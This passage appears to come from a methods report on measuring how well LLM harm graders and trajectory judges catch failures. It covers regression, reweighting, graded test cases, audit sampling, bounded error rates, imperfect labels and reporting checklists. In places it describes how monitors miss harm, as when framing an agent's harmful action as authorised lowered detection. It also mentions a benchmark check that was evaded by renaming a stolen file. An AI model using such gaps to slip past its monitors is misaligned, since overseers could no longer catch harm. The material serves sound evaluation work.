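Failures differ in many ways, and the differences often go together. Long answers may also be the ones that only imply harm, for example, and a team that sorted failures by length alone might blame length for misses that have another cause. Logistic regression separates the two. It models the chance p that the grader flags a failure as

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …,

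where each x is a feature of the failure and each b is that feature's effect with the others held constant.

Suppose a regression on a grader's validation failures gives b₀ = 3, an effect of −2.5 for implied harm and an effect of −0.5 for a long answer. The grader then catches these shares of each kind:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit harm | 95% | 92% |
| Implied harm | 62% | 50% |

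If the harm is implied in 10% of the short failures and 80% of the long ones, the grader catches 92% of the short failures and 58% of the long ones. Most of this gap comes from implied harm, although it looks like a large effect of length.

Elie and Coste found something similar in their smear-test data. Routine reading detected disease in 95% of affected women who carried human papillomavirus, the cause of cervical cancer, and in 64% of those who tested negative for the virus. Smoking, European origin and education also seemed to affect the test's accuracy, but none had an independent effect once the regression included the virus, study setting and age.

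*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes regressions of this kind for language-model graders. The models can include features of both the grader and the output, and a term for each pairing of grader and AI system, which shows whether a grader is unusually lenient towards one system. The paper's examples use simulated data, so they illustrate the method but don't measure any real grader's bias. A regression can't adjust for a feature that nobody recorded, and its estimates are imprecise if the validation set contains only a handful of subtle failures.

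### Reweighting to the target's case mix

A team that measures sensitivity separately for each kind of failure can calculate the overall sensitivity for a different mix. In the 200-failure example, reweighting to the target's mix lowers the grader's overall sensitivity from 0.895 to 0.51. If the validation set contains 900 blatant failures and 100 subtle ones, reweighting also widens the interval around the estimate from about ±2 percentage points to about ±8, because the estimate then depends mostly on the 100 subtle cases.

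Choosing the weights is circular because the team has to know the mix of true failures in the target set, including the ones the grader missed, which it hasn't seen. It would be more honest for the team to report the result for every mix that seems plausible. The grader in the example flagged 102 outputs, with no false alarms.

| Share of target failures that are subtle | Reweighted sensitivity | Estimated failures |
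|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in the validation set | 0.895 | 114 |
| 30% | 0.785 | 130 |
| 50% | 0.675 | 151 |
| 70% | 0.565 | 181 |
| 90% | 0.455 | 224 |

A developer who considered anything from 30% to 90% plausible would report between 130 and 224 failures.

Sorting the 102 flagged outputs by kind and scaling up each count, as in the earlier example, removes the need to guess the mix of failures. But the estimate is reliable only if the grader catches 40% of subtle failures in the target set, as it did in the validation set. The target set's subtle failures may be harder to catch. If the grader catches only 20% of them, the 64 it flagged imply a total of 320, and if it catches 50%, they imply a total of 128. The only way to find out what share it catches is to check outputs that it passed.

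### Graded test cases

When a validation set contains too few subtle failures, a team can write more. Graded test cases present a harm at several preset levels of severity or subtlety. Examples include Karne's indirect, direct and blunt requests and the four severity levels in *BingoGuard*. Ideally, only one feature changes between levels, and people who don't know the intended level confirm that the harm stays the same. The set also needs harmless cases at each level. Without them, a grader that flags anything worded indirectly would appear to be good at recognising subtle harm. Guards retrained only on reworded harmful requests had the same fault.

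Setia and colleagues built a five-level set for two harmful agent tasks. The agent ran the same command and left the same final state at every level, and only the required report or the framing of the task changed. The trajectory judge caught the harm in 4 of 6 runs with a bare instruction, and in 4 of 6 when the agent had to summarise its work and confirm that it had complied. When the task also described the action as authorised, the judge caught 1 of 6. The judge that inspected only the final state caught all 30 runs, as it should have, since it was not shown the wording.

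The design is sound, but six runs per level are too few for a firm result. A drop from 4 in 6 to 1 in 6 could easily be chance (p = 0.24). The agent also tended to add its own checks at the higher levels, so the trajectories differed in more than the requested wording.

Graded cases measure how a grader's sensitivity changes with a chosen feature. They can't show how common each level is among real failures, and the grader may do better or worse on real failures of the same apparent subtlety. People write cases and checks for the failures they can imagine. For example, Setia and colleagues describe an automatic check in an existing benchmark that looked for a stolen file at one location and reported no harm when an agent saved the file under another name. If a language model writes the cases, they may share a style that makes them unusually easy or hard to flag.

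Natural cases may also fall between the levels. *Effects of disease severity distribution on the performance of quantitative diagnostic methods* describes a similar problem in medicine, where clinics see more borderline patients than early studies of a test do. A team can check whether its invented cases are hard enough by also running the grader on any natural subtle failures the team has. If the grader catches 60% of the invented cases but only 25% of the natural ones, the invented set is too easy.

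### Labelling a random sample of the target

A random sample of the target outputs has, on average, the same mix of blatant and subtle failures as the whole target set, so the team doesn't need a sensitivity estimate from other data. The share of sampled outputs that people judge harmful estimates the failure rate, and the share of those failures that the grader flagged estimates its sensitivity. When failures are rare, this method requires many labels. If 200 of 100,000 outputs are failures, labeling a random 5,000 would find about 10 of them. If the grader flagged 5 of those 10, the confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from 24% to 76%.

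A team can get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels by checking every flagged output and a random sample of the rest. In the example, people would read the 102 flagged outputs and 10,000 of the 99,898 unflagged ones, and would find about 10 of the 98 missed failures. Each of those 10 represents about 10 failures among all the unflagged outputs, which gives an estimate of 202 failures in total, with a 95% interval from about 150 to 286. The corresponding interval for the grader's sensitivity would be 36% to 68%. A simple random sample of the same size would give a wider interval for the number of failures, from about 121 to 306.

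Without the scaling up, verification bias would raise the measured sensitivity to 91%. Even if people label 1,000 unflagged outputs and find no harm, the true failure rate among unflagged outputs could be as high as 0.3%, or about 300 in 100,000.

Ameur and colleagues recommend a more elaborate version of this audit. A statistical model first predicts every output's label from the judge's verdict and other features. For each output that people check, the method adds the difference between the human label and the prediction, divided by that output's chance of being selected. Errors in the predictions cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased even if the model is poor. The method requires correct human labels and random selection with known probabilities.

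Standard intervals become unreliable if teams stop labelling as soon as the interval looks narrow enough. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 attempts each, recalculating an ordinary 95% interval after every attempt. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. An interval designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5%, though it was wider.

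### How many labels cover many kinds of case?

Labels from a separate validation set run out quickly when there are many kinds of case. Ameur and colleagues simulated agents' attempts at tasks and sorted them by four lengths, four types of task and three levels of tool use, which makes 48 cells. They counted a cell as covered if it contained at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures from the validation set. The last column shows the average error, in percentage points, when they corrected each cell with its own error rates where possible and used overall rates elsewhere.

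| Validation labels | Share of target attempts in covered cells | Average error of the corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 20.9% | 18.8 |
| 1,200 | 42.1% | 15.8 |
| 2,400 | 64.3% | 11.9 |
| 4,800 | 80.5% | 7.7 |

Eight times as many labels still left almost a fifth of the attempts uncovered. A random audit of 12% of the target attempts had an average error of only 1.8 to 2.0 points. Ameur and colleagues don't say how many attempts the target set contained, so we can't compare the number of labels the two approaches used. Coverage would probably be harder for harm, because five failures in every cell are hard to collect when failures are rare.

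The range that Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting for uncovered cases can be too wide to use when harms are rare. If failures among the covered kinds of output make up 0.15% of all outputs, and the uncovered kinds make up 2% of all outputs, the overall failure rate is between 0.15% and 2.15%. Outside evidence can narrow this range. If a team has good reason to believe that at most 5% of the uncovered outputs are failures, the upper end falls to 0.25%, though that figure depends on the belief being correct.

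Adding more graders doesn't solve the problem by itself. Three judges' pattern of agreement can reveal each judge's error rates without human labels if their errors are unrelated within each kind of case, but judges often make the same mistakes. When Ameur and colleagues increased this overlap in a simulation, the method's average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points, while the average error of a random human audit of 10% of cases stayed below 1 point.

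### Limiting the grader's error rates to a plausible range

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, propose a way to get more from a small number of human labels. Their method combines a few outputs labelled by both people and a judge with many labelled only by the judge. It estimates the failure rate and the judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate by finding the values that best fit all the labels, while keeping the judge's two rates within set bounds. The bounds stop a small, unlucky sample of human labels from pulling the estimate towards implausible values.

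A second version divides the outputs into equal-sized groups by the judge's confidence, and gives each group its own failure rate, error rates and bounds. When human labels were scarce, this version reduced the average squared error on SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers, by more than 30% compared with the best alternative. The version without groups reduced it by about 9%.

The bounds come from the same small set of human labels. For each error rate, Shen and colleagues use a 75% credible interval. Given the labels and a neutral starting assumption, the true value has a one in four chance of lying outside this range, even if every assumption holds. If the judge caught 8 of 10 labelled failures, the bounds on its sensitivity would be about 60% and 88%. Shen and colleagues accept some bias in return for less random error. They warn that bounds that are too tight and wrong cause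 bias, and acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover using the same labels twice.

The method also assumes that the human-labelled outputs and the rest come from the same source. Bounds calculated from a validation set of mostly blatant harms would exclude the true value for a target set of mostly subtle ones. Grouping by confidence may not help with failures that a judge confidently passes, because they end up in the same group as ordinary harmless outputs.

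### When the labellers miss harm too

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct, but people also overlook subtle harm. Pavlou and colleagues explain that an imperfect reference standard can raise or lower measured sensitivity, depending on whether it errs on the same cases as the test. Suppose a random sample contains 100 blatant and 100 subtle failures, and the labellers recognise all of the blatant ones and half of the subtle ones. If the grader catches 95 blatant and 40 subtle failures, its true sensitivity is 67.5%, but its measured sensitivity depends on how many of those 40 the labellers also recognised.

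| Subtle failures that the grader catches | Caught, of the 150 that labellers recognise | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Only ones that the labellers also recognise | 135 | 90% |
| Equal numbers that labellers recognise and miss | 115 | 77% |
| Only ones that the labellers miss | 95 | 63% |

Measured sensitivity is too high in the first two cases, even though the sample has the right mix. The third case is less likely, since labellers and graders probably both respond to obvious harm. In the last two cases, the table of results would also show correct flags as false alarms.

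OS-Harm's human annotators judged each episode from its trajectory, so any harm visible only in the final state would be missing from the 61 failures. This favours the judge that reads trajectories. The judge that read the final state flagged 14 of the 86 episodes labelled harmless, while the trajectory judge flagged 6. Some of the final-state judge's 14 flags may be real harms that the annotators couldn't see, but they may also be mistakes.

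Pavlou and colleagues describe several remedies from medicine. Researchers can combine several tests into one reference standard, compare the test with what later happens to patients, or adjust the results using outside evidence about the reference standard's errors. A team validating a grader could similarly add specialist reviewers, run any code in the output, or follow up what users did with the advice. Labellers should also not see the grader's verdict, because a flag may prompt them to search harder for harm.

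### What medical standards would require of a grader report

Medicine has two widely used checklists for studies of test accuracy. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that researchers should report. Reviewers use the questions in *QUADAS-2* (University of Bristol) to judge whether a study's design could have biased its results. The table adapts the most relevant requirements to harm graders.

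| Medical requirement | Equivalent in a grader report |
|---|---|
| The test's intended use | The AI systems and kinds of output to which the sensitivity should apply |
| How researchers found participants, and whether they took a consecutive or random series | Where the outputs came from, how the team selected them and which ones it dropped |
| The severity of disease in people who have it, and the other conditions of people who don't | The numbers of blatant and subtle failures, and of plain and borderline harmless outputs |
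| The test in enough detail to repeat it, with a threshold chosen in advance | The grader's version, exact prompt, inputs and threshold, and when the team chose the threshold |
| The reference standard, and whether assessors knew the test result | Who labelled the outputs, by what definition of harm, with what information, and whether they saw the grader's verdict |
| Whether every participant received the same reference standard | How many flagged and unflagged outputs people labelled, and how the team chose them |
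| Indeterminate and missing results | The number of missing verdicts and disputed labels, and how the team counted them |
| Test results cross-tabulated against the reference standard, with intervals | Counts of caught and missed failures for each kind, and of false alarms, with intervals |

The severity requirement lets readers reweight sensitivity for their own mix of cases. EQUATOR Network's *21a. Participants with and without the target condition* gives the example of an exercise test for coronary artery disease, whose sensitivity was 39% in patients with one diseased vessel, 58% with two and 77% with three. If 70% of a doctor's affected patients had one diseased vessel, 20% had two and 10% had three, the doctor could expect a sensitivity of about 47%.

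The exact prompt belongs in the report because small changes to it can greatly change the results. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 prompts with a single judge model, and the measured harmful-response rate for DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Much of the variation came from rewording alone.

The grader's inputs can matter more than the choice of grader. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, to find unsupported claims with and without the source material. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. The task was fact-checking, but a harm grader that can't see a user's earlier messages may have the same difficulty.

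Missing verdicts can also change the result. In the browser environment, Setia and colleagues compared their two judges on only 49 of 75 episodes, because at least one judge gave no verdict on the others. For indeterminate results in medicine, Pavlou and colleagues recommend a conservative rule that counts them as misses if the patient has the disease and as false alarms if not. In their example of scans for coronary disease, this rule gave an area under the ROC curve of 0.93, while other ways of handling unreadable scans gave 0.96 to 0.99.

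Both checklists have newer versions. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds 18 new or modified items for medical AI, including descriptions of how researchers handled their datasets. The University of Bristol now recommends QUADAS-3, published in February 2026. Reviewers using it first describe an ideal study for their question, then judge each accuracy estimate separately instead of giving one verdict on the whole study. Separate judgments suit harm graders well because one validation study may give a sound estimate for blatant failures and a poor one for subtle failures.

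A checklist alone may not change much. Bossuyt and colleagues report that after the first version of the STARD checklist appeared in 2003, medical studies included an average of only 1.4 more of its items.
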